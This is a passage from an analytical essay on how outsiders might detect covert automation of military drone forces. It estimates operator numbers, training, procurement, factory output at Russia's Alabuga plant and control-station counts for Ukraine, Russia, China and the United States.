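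The Atlas footage raises the same problem. According to SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft*, the system identified the command vehicle among three similar-looking targets on its own and sent drones after it. The weapon was semi-autonomous if a person confirmed that choice before the strike and fully autonomous if nobody did, but the number of drones per person would be the same in both cases.

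### Judging each target

Most of these experiments tested how many vehicles a person can keep busy, which is a different skill from deciding what the vehicles may attack. Cummings and Mitchell's operators started with a plan that already specified the targets. In the OFFSET exercises, the targets were printed square codes that a drone's camera could read easily, so nobody had to decide from a blurred picture whether a man was carrying a rifle or a shovel. The software used a table to look up whether a code stood for a civilian, an enemy or a bomb, and a recognised code triggered whatever response the vehicle had to make.

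The basic estimate shows how much difference this could make. Suppose each road-searching drone finds a possible target after 90 seconds, and the operator needs a minute to judge it on top of the usual 10 seconds. The interaction time rises to 70 seconds, and the span of control drops from ten to about two:

(90 + 70) ÷ 70 ≈ 2.3

If the operator hurries and spends only five seconds on each approval, the interaction time is 15 seconds and the span is seven, three times as large, although the drones are unchanged.

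None of these experiments measured how many mistakes people make when approving many attacks in quick succession, so they do not show how much worse hurried judgement is. The nearest evidence is the simulator version in which the computer fired unless the operator objected. It tested a veto over targets chosen in advance, but the result is still worrying because those operators also failed to notice when aircraft needed them. Cummings and Mitchell warned more generally that as automation takes on more authority, people lose track of the situation and become biased towards the computer's choices.

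If an operator misses a message from a weapon, the attack is delayed when the weapon needs approval to fire, but goes ahead when the weapon fires unless someone objects. A state that wants each operator to control a very large number of weapons has a reason to prefer the second arrangement, since operators then have to act only to stop an attack. A weapon that fires unless someone objects counts as autonomous if software also picks its targets.

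### What this does to the operator count

The force in the earlier example, with 1,000 vehicles in action and a staffing factor of 3, would need 750 operators if each controlled four vehicles, as in Cummings and Mitchell's simulator. It would need 375 if each controlled eight, as with the robots in Olsen and Wood's search task, and only 30 if one person could really handle 100 vehicles at once. An analyst who counts 100 operators could report that 650 are missing or that the force has 70 more than it needs, depending on the ratio assumed.

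She can narrow this down if she knows what the vehicles are and what the operators do. Results for strike aircraft with separate routes and timetables are a poor guide to a swarm of small drones searching a town, and results for either are a poor guide when operators have to judge every target from video. The army's exercises would help here too, if she could see how many vehicles each person handles and how often a vehicle prompts its operator for a decision.

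The published results also go out of date quickly. Better navigation software lets a vehicle fly unattended for longer, and better displays shorten the time an operator spends on each one. Like automated steering, both are compatible with a promise of human control, so a state can adopt them openly. Civilian companies also want each operator to control more vehicles. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams argues that large-scale drone delivery will require making one person responsible for many drones.

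As more honest forces need few operators, a low operator count becomes weaker evidence of covert automation. Suppose only 5% of honest forces, but nearly all covertly automated ones, had fewer than one operator for every 20 vehicles in action. Finding so few operators in a force would then raise the odds that it was covertly automated almost twentyfold. Once half of all honest forces have that few, the same finding can at most double the odds.

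A government can also prepare an excuse for training few operators by announcing that one soldier can control 200 drones, whether or not that is true. Outsiders would then have to show that its operators can't control that many, and for that they need to know which decisions the operators actually make.

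## Operators and drones in forces that can be observed

An analyst can't tell whether a force has too few operators until she knows how many drones and operators an ordinary force has. Most of the evidence comes from Ukraine and Russia, which use small drones in very large numbers and whose officials talk about them often. But both countries are at war, so they use up drones much faster than a peacetime army would, and their officials have reasons to exaggerate their own strength or the enemy's.

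### Drones made or bought

Most of the drones in this war are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by live video and usually crashes into the target. Ukraine made about 2 million drones in 2024, more than 1.5 million of them FPV drones, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Independent analysts estimated that it made about 4 million flying and naval drones in 2025, according to TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial* (2026).

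Figures for Ukrainian drone production in 2026 range from 5 million to 10 million, partly because some are plans and others are capacity. TechRadar thought that Ukrainian industry could reach 5 or 6 million. Ukraine's defence ministry planned more than 7 million, but a Ukrainian major warned in 24 Канал's *Украина планирует произвести 7 миллионов дронов в 2026 году* (2026) that the funding was uncertain. In *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026), the national security council said that more than 160 manufacturers could build 8 million if funded. A serving soldier and former member of parliament spoke of 8 to 9 million FPV drones in UA.NEWS's *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). President Zelensky said that the country "produces" 10 million drones a year, but TechRadar's *L’Ukraine veut produire jusqu’à 20 millions de drones*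 presents that figure as capacity. An analyst who mistakes capacity for output could overestimate Ukraine's production by millions of drones.

The Russian figures disagree even more. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said Russia planned to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026, according to Новини.LIVE's *Сырский* (2026). TechRadar cites Ukrainian intelligence assessments of 1.2 to 1.8 million Russian drones a year. The first figure is a plan rather than actual output, and the second may be older, but the first is still four to six times the second, and both come from Ukrainian intelligence. The defence news site Defence24, in *Putin’s last chance?*, calls the production estimates for both countries highly uncertain.

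The available figures are too narrow to use for the United States and too broad for China. UA.NEWS mentions a Pentagon order for 1,320 Ukrainian FPV drones, about three hours of Ukraine's average drone output in 2025, but one order doesn't show how many drones the Pentagon buys in a year. TechRadar reports that China makes about 2 million drones a year, the great majority of them basic civilian models.

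### People in drone units

Russia set up a separate branch for drones, the Unmanned Systems Forces, in November 2025. Its growth is easier to follow than Russian production. Robert Brovdi, commander of the Ukrainian branch of the same name, said that Russia's drone troops had grown from 86,000 at the start of 2026 to 114,000 by 1 May (Kyiv Independent, *Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success, Unmanned Systems Forces commander says*, 2026). Syrskyi put the number at 101,000 in early April and said that Russia aimed to reach 165,500 by the end of the year (Terajima, *Russia plans to increase its Unmanned Systems Forces to 165,500*, 2026). He also said that Russia wanted more than 200,000 by 2030 (*In 2026, Russia plans to double the number of unmanned systems troops*).

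These numbers are consistent. The branch grew by about 7,000 people a month until May, and it would need to add about 6,400 a month after that to reach the target. But the numbers all come from Ukrainian commanders, who probably rely on the same intelligence, so their agreement adds little evidence that the numbers are accurate.

The Russian totals also include everyone in the drone units, and none gives the share who fly. In a campaign for 15,000 recruits, Ukraine's drone units sought analysts of public information and camouflage specialists as well as pilots, according to Airforce Technology's *Ukraine wants 15,000 recruits to help create drone ‘kill zone’*.

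Growth in the branch also does not measure how many operators Russia trains. Before the branch existed, Russian drone operators had no military specialty of their own, and commanders could send them into assaults as infantry, according to UNN's *Russia plans to double the number of drone units* (2026). Some of the new arrivals may therefore be experienced operators who moved from other units. Matlack and Gill reported a target of 1.5 million trained operators by 2030, which must include many people outside the branch, since the branch is planned to have only a little over 200,000.

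An analyst who counted only Ukraine's drone branch would miss a large share of the country's drone operators. Радіо Свобода's *Сили безпілотних систем* reports that the branch has 2.5% of the armed forces' personnel and makes 35% of hits on enemy targets. If the armed forces have around 900,000 people, the branch has about 22,500. UNN notes that Ukraine spreads its drone units across the services, so many of the other hits must come from drone crews in ordinary brigades.

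### Course lengths

*One-Day Warriors*, a trade publication article by Raheja, reports that training an FPV pilot in Ukraine takes up to five weeks, or one to three months for full proficiency, with 20 to 200 hours of practice. A US Army course at Fort Novosel lasts three weeks, and students spend 20 to 25 hours in a simulator before they fly real drones. A course at the Pendleton test range in Oregon lasts two weeks.

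The training course takes up only part of the time between signing up and operating drones. Ukraine ran a large recruitment campaign for its drone forces in autumn 2025, and the major who spoke to 24 Канал expected those recruits to be operating drones in February or March, three to six months after they signed up.

An estimate of operator numbers based on school places depends on the course length. A school with 100 places can graduate about 1,000 operators a year if the course takes five weeks, but only 400 if it takes three months. An analyst who has photographed the school but guessed the course length could be wrong by a factor of 2.5.

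The table collects the figures. A dash marks a gap in the evidence and does not mean that the state keeps the number secret.

| Country | Drones made or bought | People in drone units | Operators trained per year | Course length | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | About 2 million in 2024 (CSIS); about 4 million in 2025 (TechRadar); 5 to 10 million expected, planned or claimed for 2026 | 2.5% of the armed forces in the drone branch (Радіо Свобода); crews elsewhere not included | — | FPV: up to five weeks, or one to three months for full proficiency (Raheja) | Fair for 2024; later figures mix output, plans and capacity |
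| Russia | 1.2 to 1.8 million a year (TechRadar); 7.3 million FPV planned for 2026 (Новини.LIVE) | 114,000 on 1 May 2026 (Kyiv Independent); 165,500 planned for year-end (Terajima) | — | — | Almost all from Ukrainian officials |
| United States | One order for 1,320 FPV drones (UA.NEWS) | — | — | FPV: two to three weeks (Raheja) | Single examples, not national totals |
| China | About 2 million a year, mostly civilian (TechRadar) | — | — | — | One rough estimate |

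The column for operators trained per year is empty for all four countries, although the argument from missing operators depends on it more than on any other column.

### Drones per operator

Only Russia has figures for both drones and people in the same year. If its drone troops grow steadily from 86,000 to 165,500 during 2026, they will average about 126,000. The planned 7.3 million FPV drones would then be 58 per person in the branch, and the lower production estimates would give 10 to 14. If only a third of these people are operators, which is a guess, there would be 174 drones per operator under the plan, or 29 to 43 under the lower estimates.

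Even at 174 drones a year, an operator would fly only about one every two days. One person can easily do that by hand, since an FPV drone usually makes a single flight. On these figures Russia has no shortage of operators, although the ratio might look alarming to someone used to counting aircraft.

The number of drone flights gives a rough check on how many operators Ukraine needs. Its drone operators carried out almost 357,000 missions in April 2026, according to Новини.LIVE, or about 11,900 a day. If each operator on duty flew four missions a day and the force employed two operators for every one on duty, it needed about 6,000 operators. If each flew one mission a day, it needed about 24,000. A foreign analyst could make this calculation without observing any training schools, but only because Ukraine is fighting and publishes its mission counts.

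The same figures also show how an honest force can produce a false alarm. If Ukraine met its plan to make 8 to 9 million FPV drones in 2026, it would make about 700,000 a month, or two for every mission that its operators flew in April. Someone looking for covert automation might suspect that the extra drones don't need operators. But production may fall short of the plan, some drones break before take-off, a mission can use more than one drone, and an army that expects heavier fighting will want a reserve.

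Losses of operators can also distort the ratio. Russia's elite drone unit, Rubicon, hunts Ukrainian drone crews, and one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a week, according to *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. Ukraine also targets Russian crews, and Новини.LIVE reports a Ukrainian claim that Ukrainian drone units suppressed more than 7,700 positions of Russian drone pilots in April. A brigade that lost that share of its operators in a week would have far more drones than the survivors could fly, even if it had automated nothing.

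The ratio of drones to operators depends most on the type of vehicle. The Reaper is a large US drone flown by a pilot and a sensor operator, who works the cameras. Keeping one Reaper in the air around the clock takes six people in three shifts. That is about 0.17 aircraft per operator, or a thousandth of the highest ratio for Russia. The ratios differ mainly because a Reaper crew spends hours flying an aircraft that is reused for many missions, whereas an FPV pilot uses up a cheap drone in one short flight. Software has little to do with the difference.

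A national average that combines large drones and FPV drones is therefore almost meaningless. Suppose an air force has 100 large drones and 600 operators, and then the army buys 60,000 FPV drones and trains another 600 people to fly them. The country's ratio jumps from 0.17 drones per operator to 50, although people still steer every drone. An analyst has to calculate the ratio separately for each type of drone, so she needs to know which type each operator learned to fly.

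### What automated navigation changes

Ukrainian companies sell modules that steer an FPV drone over the last stretch to its target. The pilot flies to the area, finds a truck in the video and flips a switch. Software then follows the truck's image and steers the drone into it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. One company's module, which includes a camera and a small computer, costs $50 to $100, according to CSIS. A person still chooses the target, so the drone is semi-autonomous.

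CSIS reports that such navigation raised the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to 70–80%. The figures describe the war around the end of 2024 and come from interviews with Ukrainian officers and with companies, some of which sell the technology. Several interviewees from different organisations agreed on the numbers, but nobody seems to have run a trial comparing similar pilots on similar targets with and without the software.

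The size of the improvement also depends on the pilot. In the same study, front-line operators said that FPV missions typically succeed 10 to 15% of the time, but 30 to 50% with highly skilled pilots. If the software brings everyone to 70–80%, a beginner might hit five times as often and an expert perhaps twice as often. This supports the claim that the software lowers the skill required. However, success here usually means only that the drone hits the tank or trench somewhere, not necessarily at its weakest point.

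Better navigation can greatly reduce the number of operators a force needs without changing who decides. If 15% of flights succeed, a force needs about 6,700 flights a day to make 1,000 hits. With four flights a day per operator and a staffing factor of 2, that takes about 3,300 operators. At 75% success, it needs about 1,300 flights a day and 670 operators. CSIS's interviews suggest a similar reduction in drones, from eight or nine per target to one or two.

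When drones become more accurate, a force needs fewer drones and fewer operators, so an outsider should expect both to fall and the number of drones per operator to stay about the same. If a state trains fewer operators but keeps buying more drones, better accuracy alone doesn't explain it. The state may be stockpiling drones, or it may have automated more than the last stretch of the flight.

These modules could hardly have affected national totals in 2024, when Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, or about 0.5% of the drones it made that year. By the time Euromaidan Press published *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, both armies were using drones that could lock on to a target and pursue it.

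### Weeks of training in one day

CSIS also reports that people can now learn to operate drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, which its summary contrasts with the long flight training of the past. The evidence is weaker than the summary suggests. The claim that training takes hours or minutes comes from a conversation with one Ukrainian drone instructor, and in the study's own account of the schools, the day covers only the autonomous functions, while students also learn to fly by hand.

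Pilots who use targeting software still have to learn to fly, because most of the flight is still manual. With VGI-9, a widely used targeting system, the pilot flies the drone to the area, gets it through or around the jamming, and finds and confirms a target before the software takes over. The makers of another system say that operators can learn the principles of targeting in a day and improve with practice. That day therefore comes on top of the weeks of flight training. I found no evidence that any army has replaced a full FPV course with a single day.

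Raheja argues that this could happen. In his proposal, software would do 80 to 90% of the flying, and recruits would spend the morning in a simulator and the afternoon supervising drones. He reports no trial of this training.

Some things already shorten training. A drone that holds itself steady is much easier to fly than an FPV drone, whose pilot has to control its tilt, rotation and power by hand. Simulators let beginners crash without destroying drones. Recruits who already have technical skills may learn faster, which is one reason for Russia to look for them among students. An army can also shorten training by accepting worse pilots, and UNN cites experts who blamed poor skills in Russia's drone units on rushed courses in the combat zone.

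Finding targets may be the hardest task to automate. A Ukrainian drone officer told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, drones with AI assistance regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could see. Until that improves, operators with only one day of training will be able to launch drones but may struggle to find targets.

If one-day courses ever work, counting trained operators in peacetime will reveal even less, because a state planning an attack could train its operators the week before the attack instead of a few months before.

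### Ukraine's aim of removing operators

Ukraine has announced that it wants fewer people operating its drones. Its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that the country "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield". According to The Cipher Brief, the near-term goal is to let operators control drones from anywhere in Ukraine, and the ultimate goal is full autonomy. Ukraine wants this because Russia deliberately targets drone crews and because it is short of soldiers. Fedorov disclosed that 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave, and many front-line units have only 50 to 60% of their authorised strength.

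Remote control would empty the dugouts near the front without reducing the number of operators, since the same people could work from an office in Lviv. An outsider who estimated the number of operators from front-line positions would see a sharp fall unrelated to autonomy. Full autonomy would reduce the total, but Ukraine has openly declared that aim. CSIS found that Ukrainian officers and manufacturers also want to replace soldiers with machines, but are committed to keeping humans in charge of decisions to attack.

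Ukraine's Octopus interceptor is an openly described exception to human approval. It is designed to destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception, according to The Cipher Brief. If the number of operators in Ukraine fell, there would therefore be a public explanation, but outsiders would still have to check whether the machines did only what the government had announced.

For now, Ukraine seems to be adding people. It was looking for those 15,000 recruits in spring 2026, and by September it was forming its second new drone brigade of the year. One developer told Euromaidan Press that autonomy could let one operator control strikes on several targets at once and greatly reduce the need for operators. But the article's interviewees agreed that both armies still needed skilled people.

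### How outsiders learn the numbers

Armies that need thousands of operators have to advertise, and the advertisements reveal a lot about their drone forces. Ukraine's campaign for 15,000 recruits revealed the kinds of job on offer and the existence of three specialised training centres. Recruitment also revealed a new brigade, the 446th, according to *Second drone brigade in two months* (Stanovych, 2026), which relied on unofficial sources. Russia's defence ministry appealed to students and technically minded young people by promising not to transfer them to assault infantry, according to UNN. Russia also uses private piloting schools, so a count of places at military schools would miss part of its training.

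Outsiders have worked out much of the structure of Russia's drone branch even though Russia keeps most details secret. In September 2026, Defence24 published a list of brigades and regiments and warned that many changes remained unknown. Militarnyi's *Russia Establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026) followed in November with a reconstruction by the Polish analyst Ireneusz Kulesza. The September list placed a drone regiment, the 65th, in the Leningrad military district, where Kulesza later listed the 37th brigade, which Russia had built from that regiment.

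The two lists also show how uncertain such work is. Defence24 placed the 25th brigade in the Southern military district, but Kulesza assigned the 27th to that district and treated the 25th's chain of command as unconfirmed. Either Russia reorganised between the two lists or one of them is wrong. Even a correct list would not give the number of operators. A regiment that becomes a brigade on paper may not receive its additional personnel for months, and outsiders have to guess how many of its people fly drones.

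This visibility probably depends on the war. Russia and Ukraine need recruits urgently, their soldiers talk about their work, and each side's intelligence service studies the other and publishes what suits it. A country at peace can train operators slowly at existing bases and has less reason to advertise for recruits. If outsiders see no training there, they can't tell whether the state trains nobody, which would be an operator shortfall, or trains people out of sight.

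That problem matters most for China. The state television footage of one soldier with 200 drones does not show how many such soldiers the Chinese military trains or how long their training lasts. China's large civilian drone industry may also supply recruits who already know how to fly drones, and they would not appear in a count of military school places. The table's empty cells for China are not evidence that China hides its training or has few operators. Before drawing either conclusion, someone would have to search Chinese recruitment notices, military academies' course lists and the armed forces' own newspapers, and even a careful search could miss courses that individual units run themselves.

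## Purchases, factories, stockpiles and tests

A state that trains its operators out of sight still has to buy parts and build, store and test its drones. Outsiders can follow some of this through published tenders, customs records, satellite images and leaks. Most of what they find only indicates how many drones the state is building, because a drone aimed by software contains nearly the same parts as one aimed by a person. An analyst looking for covert automation needs to find items that a force would buy only if people controlled its drones, or only if software did.

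### Chinese military tenders

Armies that buy software from private companies have to issue notices describing what they want. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has recently published two studies of such notices from China.

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, awarded in 2023 and 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and a language model, and checked part of the model's work by hand. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations. Of the 338 that won two or more, almost three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, but state firms and institutes with military ties took eleven of the top fifteen places. Most contracts were small. The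 2,090 notices that gave a price totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each.

An analyst who watched only the big arms manufacturers would therefore miss many of the PLA's software purchases. A program that lets a drone choose its own targets could come from a young private company and cost too little to stand out in a defence budget.

The second study covers an earlier stage of buying, when the army has described what it wants but has not yet chosen a supplier. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in the same two years. The researchers used a language model to translate the requests, then read a large subset, consulting the Chinese text where it mattered. Most of the requests about targeting concerned finding, identifying and tracking targets. Some were for software to recognise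 camouflaged people or to help missiles tell a target from the background. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once at distances of over 200 miles.

An analyst cannot determine from any of this whether a person or the weapon would decide to attack, because permitted semi-autonomous weapons need the same software. The missile request comes closest to describing a weapon that picks its own target, but guided missiles have long had to distinguish a ship from the waves after a person fired them at it.

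Finding a tender for target-recognition software barely raises the odds that a state is covertly automating its forces, because most honest modern armies would publish one too. If 95% of covertly automating states and 80% of honest modern armies would do so, the tender multiplies the odds by 95 ÷ 80, or about 1.2. These percentages are invented, but the share of honest armies must be high, since Probasco and colleagues point to comparable American, Israeli and Ukrainian systems.

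Probasco and colleagues also set aside most of the relevant requests for later work, including nearly all those on robotics and autonomous vehicles, and they do not know whether the PLA adopted anything it asked for. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes a later article in which the same researchers, using three years of requests, found that the PLA was testing AI for unmanned combat vehicles. The PLA also buys ordinary commercial products. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* mentions tenders for DJI drones and Unitree robot dogs.

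The absence of an incriminating tender would mean even less. According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA probably publishes its requests to reach companies outside the traditional arms industry. For a secret project, it can invite a supplier it already trusts. The requests in their study are also no longer online, so a government can evidently cut off public access to them when it likes.

Onboard processors are a better indicator than software because they are physical and each drone needs its own. If a state declares that people fly its million one-way drones by hand, but buys a million small computers able to process video, the purchase doesn't fit the declaration. The usual innocent explanation is that the computers automate navigation over the last stretch of a flight. Ukrainian pilots use modules that contain a small computer for this purpose. An analyst would therefore need to know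 how much automation the state admits to before calling any processors surplus. The purchases may also be hard to find. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that the AI-related electronics in Russian drones are mostly commercial products with civilian uses.

### The Alabuga plant from above

The drone factory in Russia's Alabuga economic zone is one of the best publicly documented. It is near the city of Yelabuga, about 1,100 kilometres east of the Ukrainian border, and makes the Geran-2, the Russian version of Iran's Shahed-136, a long-range one-way drone. Analysts have studied the factory through satellite images, leaked contracts, customs data and its recruiting campaigns.

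CSIS's *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory* (2026) uses images to trace the factory's growth from two unfinished buildings in late 2021 to a complex of up to 116, including housing for roughly 20,000 workers. The analysts inferred what buildings were for from small changes around them. When the factory's security wall was extended around two new halls in February 2025, they concluded that the halls were now used for production. Tyre tracks in the snow suggested that trucks were still coming and going. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Satellite Imagery Update on Alabuga Shahed 136 Drone Factory* noted that the two main buildings had much less snow on their roofs than their neighbours. This is consistent with heated production halls, but heated warehouses would look the same.

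Floor space was a poor guide to output. In spring 2024 the Institute estimated that the plant was making almost 20 drones per working day (Seltzer and Caves, 2024, *Alabuga Drone Plant*), or about 430 a month. By early 2026, CSIS was citing reports of more than 5,500 a month, over twelve times as many. Over the same period the assembly plant expanded from two buildings to four, and its floor space grew by only 55%, from about 76,000 square metres to 118,000. Extra shifts, practice and component workshops elsewhere in the zone may explain the gap. The estimates may also be wrong, since *Russia Is Expanding Its Long Range Strike Drone Network*, from TWZ, mentions earlier estimates of roughly 2,000 a month.

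New buildings may also stand empty for a while. NV's *Russia expands Shahed drone plant in Tatarstan, satellite photos show* warns that satellite images don't show when a new hall will have working production lines. Land is an even weaker guide to production. Kyiv Post's *Russia Expands Alabuga Drone Factory by 340 Hectares and Begins Re-Exporting* (2026) reports that the Alabuga zone grew by 340 hectares in a year, but the added land produces no drones until it has working factories.

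### Stockpiles at Alabuga

Storage is also visible from above. CSIS identified several groups of warehouses around the plant and, in September 2025, an earth-covered concrete bunker measuring 36 by 23 metres. Armies usually keep explosives in such bunkers, and CSIS thinks this one may hold warheads. A second bunker seemed to be under construction in February 2026.

The size of these sites indicates how much Russia could store, but not how much it does. The three warehouses just north of the factory cover about 52,200 square metres. A Geran-2 is roughly 3.5 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, so the warehouses could hold some 6,000 assembled drones in a single layer, or more in crates. They could also hold spare parts or be empty. A stockpile also grows only when a state builds drones faster than it uses them. If Russia builds 5,500 a month, launching about 180 a day would keep its stockpile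 from growing.

If Russia does store them, the obvious reason is to save up for large attacks. By 2026 it was sometimes launching more than 1,000 long-range drones in 24 hours, according to TWZ. Each such attack would use nearly six days of Alabuga's output. Russia may also want to sell them. RNZ (2025) reports that some experts thought the plant might eventually mass-produce drones for export. Neither reason depends on whether a person or a machine chooses the targets.

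### Engines, cameras and computers

Customs records show some of what factories bring in. Seltzer and Caves found in commercial trade data that companies in the Alabuga zone imported aircraft engines, ball bearings, cameras and data-processing units in 2023.

Engines are useful for estimating output because each Geran needs exactly one. Another Russian plant makes a similar drone called the Garpiya. Defence Blog's *Russia ramps up kamikaze drone production with Chinese help* describes documents seen by Reuters that link a steady supply of Chinese engines to a jump in the plant's output, from 2,000 drones in 2024 to more than 6,000 projected for 2025. For small quadcopters, an analyst could count motors and divide by four. The quantities of batteries and explosives also track the number of drones. Autonomous and pilot-steered drones both need all of these components.

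Cameras look more promising in the case of the Geran. A drone that flies to fixed coordinates does not need one, so a camera suggests that either a person watches its video or software searches for a target. But another company was making the Albatross M5, a reconnaissance drone that needs a camera, in the same building at Alabuga, so cameras bought for the site may have been meant for that drone instead. The data-processing units are no easier to interpret, since they could go into drones, machine tools or office computers. Customs categories are too broad to show which, and analysts have misjudged parts with two plausible uses before, as they did with Iraq's aluminium tubes.

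### Leaked contracts and recruits

In February 2024 a hacking group called Prana Network published 10 gigabytes of files from Sahara Thunder, the Iranian company that brokered the Alabuga deal. *Airborne Axis* (2025), by C4ADS, a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, describes the contract in those files. Alabuga was to reach a capacity of 2,400 drones a year and make 6,000 within two and a half years. Iran would supply 6,000 kits, blueprints, and source code for several components, and provide 600,000 hours of training, or about a year of full-time work for 300 people. The training was for factory work, though an analyst who saw only the number of hours might mistake it for pilot training.

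C4ADS does not vouch for the files and could not establish who was behind the leak, but it compared them with drone parts recovered in Ukraine and with records of ship and aircraft movements. Other leaked documents, obtained by the Washington Post, passed a stricter test. The Jerusalem Post reports that a floor plan in them matched a satellite image of new construction at the plant. *Alabuga's Shahed 136 Warheads* (2024), from the Institute for Science and International Security, draws on further leaked papers to describe a plan to acquire far more warheads, and deadlier ones, than Iran had originally agreed to supply.

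The source code is the only item in the contract that might be relevant to autonomy. A factory that has the code for a drone's electronics can change how the drone behaves. But the code is also useful for building and repairing the drone under licence, so its inclusion is only weakly suspicious.

The plant needed thousands of workers, and recruiting them made secrecy difficult. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Alabuga SEZ Foreign Outreach and Student Exploitation* (2024) reports that managers called the project motorboat manufacturing and recruiters advertised the M5 as a civilian drone. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's high-security economic zone* (2026) describes the recruitment of women aged 18 to 22 from Africa, Asia and Latin America. It also reports a Ukrainian intelligence claim that Russia planned to bring in about 12,000 North Koreans by the end of 2025. The new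 housing blocks are consistent with a large influx, but CSIS notes that images cannot confirm where the workers come from or what they do.

The cover story failed, and by 2025 Russian state television was showing the assembly line. Recruitment would be much less likely to expose covert automation. A worker who glues wings or fits circuit boards can tell that the product is a weapon, but not whether its program waits for a human command. The programmers know that, and there may be only a few dozen of them.

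Neither the satellite images nor the recruiting campaigns provided evidence about autonomy. Ukrainian military intelligence found evidence that at least one Geran-2 carried AI hardware by examining a drone brought down over Ukraine, as Litnarovych describes in *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech*. A factory can start fitting such computers without adding a building.

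### Output from serial numbers

If outsiders can get hold of some of the drones, they can estimate production without seeing the factory. Suppose a factory numbers its drones 1, 2, 3 and so on, and an enemy captures a few at random. With k captured drones and a highest number of m, the standard estimate of the total is

total = m + m/k − 1

With five captured drones and a highest number of 100, the estimate is 100 + 100/5 − 1 = 119. The enemy has not seen 95 of the numbers below 100, and the five captured drones divide these into five gaps that average 19 numbers each. The gap between the highest captured number and the true end of the series is probably about as long, so the estimate adds 19 to 100.

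An estimate from five drones still has a wide margin of error. If the factory had made 180, there would be about one chance in 20 that the highest of five random serial numbers was 100 or lower. With more captures, the gaps between serial numbers shrink and the estimate becomes less uncertain.

Allied economists used a more elaborate version of this method on German tanks in the Second World War, drawing on the numbers of gearboxes and other parts. Ruggles and Brodie (1947), in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*, compared their monthly estimates with the German records that became available after the war:

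| Month | Estimate from serial numbers | Conventional intelligence estimate | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |

The first serial-number estimate was 39% too high, but the other two were within about 10% of the true figure. Conventional intelligence estimates were all four to eight times the true figure. Overestimating a country's drones by that much would make it falsely appear to have far too few operators.

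The method works only if the numbers run in order and the captured items are a fair sample. A state can defeat it by numbering its drones at random or skipping large blocks. Estimates are also unreliable early in a new series, when few drones have been captured. The Geran-2 with AI hardware that Litnarovych describes carried the board number MS001. From that number alone, the formula would estimate a total of one such drone (1 + 1/1 − 1 = 1), but one capture is too little evidence to trust the estimate. In peacetime there may be no captures, although exported drones could supply a few numbers.

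Even a perfect estimate gives only the number of drones. To learn something about how they are controlled, an analyst would need a similar estimate for the operators' equipment.

### Too few control stations

An operator needs a screen to see what the drone sees and a way to send it orders. If a state buys far fewer sets of this equipment than its drones would require, the gap is the material counterpart of an operator shortfall. The calculation is slightly simpler than the one for people:

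stations needed = vehicles in action at once ÷ vehicles per station

A station count needs no staffing factor, because three shifts can use the same seat. A force with 1,000 vehicles in action and one vehicle per station needs 3,000 operators but only 1,000 stations. At twenty vehicles per station, it needs 50 stations. A state also can't blame a shortage of stations on pilot resignations. But the station count has the same main weakness as the operator count, because the result depends on how many vehicles one station can handle.

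Counting control stations is most practical for large drones, but the drones that states own by the hundred thousand are small. A Reaper's control station fills a trailer, so it is visible in satellite images and listed in budgets. The pilot of a small FPV drone uses a handset and video goggles, which a government can buy in a shop.

Seltzer and Caves cite the US Treasury's finding that Iran's defence ministry arranged a supply of ground stations to Alabuga through a company in the United Arab Emirates. Even if outsiders learned how many stations there were, a small number would not indicate autonomy, because the Shahed-136 can follow a path defined in advance, according to Army Recognition. A station then only has to load the route before launch. If that takes five minutes, one station can prepare 288 drones in 24 hours, more than Alabuga's reported daily output of about 180.

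Someone relying on counts of operators and stations would have had no warning when Russia put AI hardware into some of its Geran drones. Preprogrammed drones need so few of both anyway that neither number had to fall. The same low counts could have caused a false alarm before the change.

The use of public mobile networks is another innocent explanation. A drone with a SIM card can connect through one, so the army does not have to buy relay masts, and the operator can sit at an ordinary computer. UNITED24 Media's *Leaked Files Reveal Russia Testing Shahed Drones Abroad Using European SIM Cards* reports that Russia acquired cards from European mobile operators while upgrading its Shaheds. An analyst who counted only military radio stations would miss any drones that communicated this way.

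The radio receivers in drones may reveal more than the ground stations, because one station can serve twenty vehicles but each vehicle needs its own receiver. If a state builds 10,000 drones and buys only 2,000 receivers, the other 8,000 drones can't be explained by each operator controlling more of them. Those drones might follow preprogrammed routes, be connected to their pilots by fibre-optic cable, or be awaiting a later delivery of radios. If they are meant for moving targets and have no cable, autonomy becomes a serious possibility.

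Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted Russian V2U drones found no communication parts for operator control, but did find a computer powerful enough for targeting software, according to CSIS's study of Russian autonomy. They learned this from the drones, not from Russian purchases. A state that wanted to hide its intentions would put a radio in every drone anyway, since receivers are cheap and the software would not have to use them.

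### Whether a state can hide the tests

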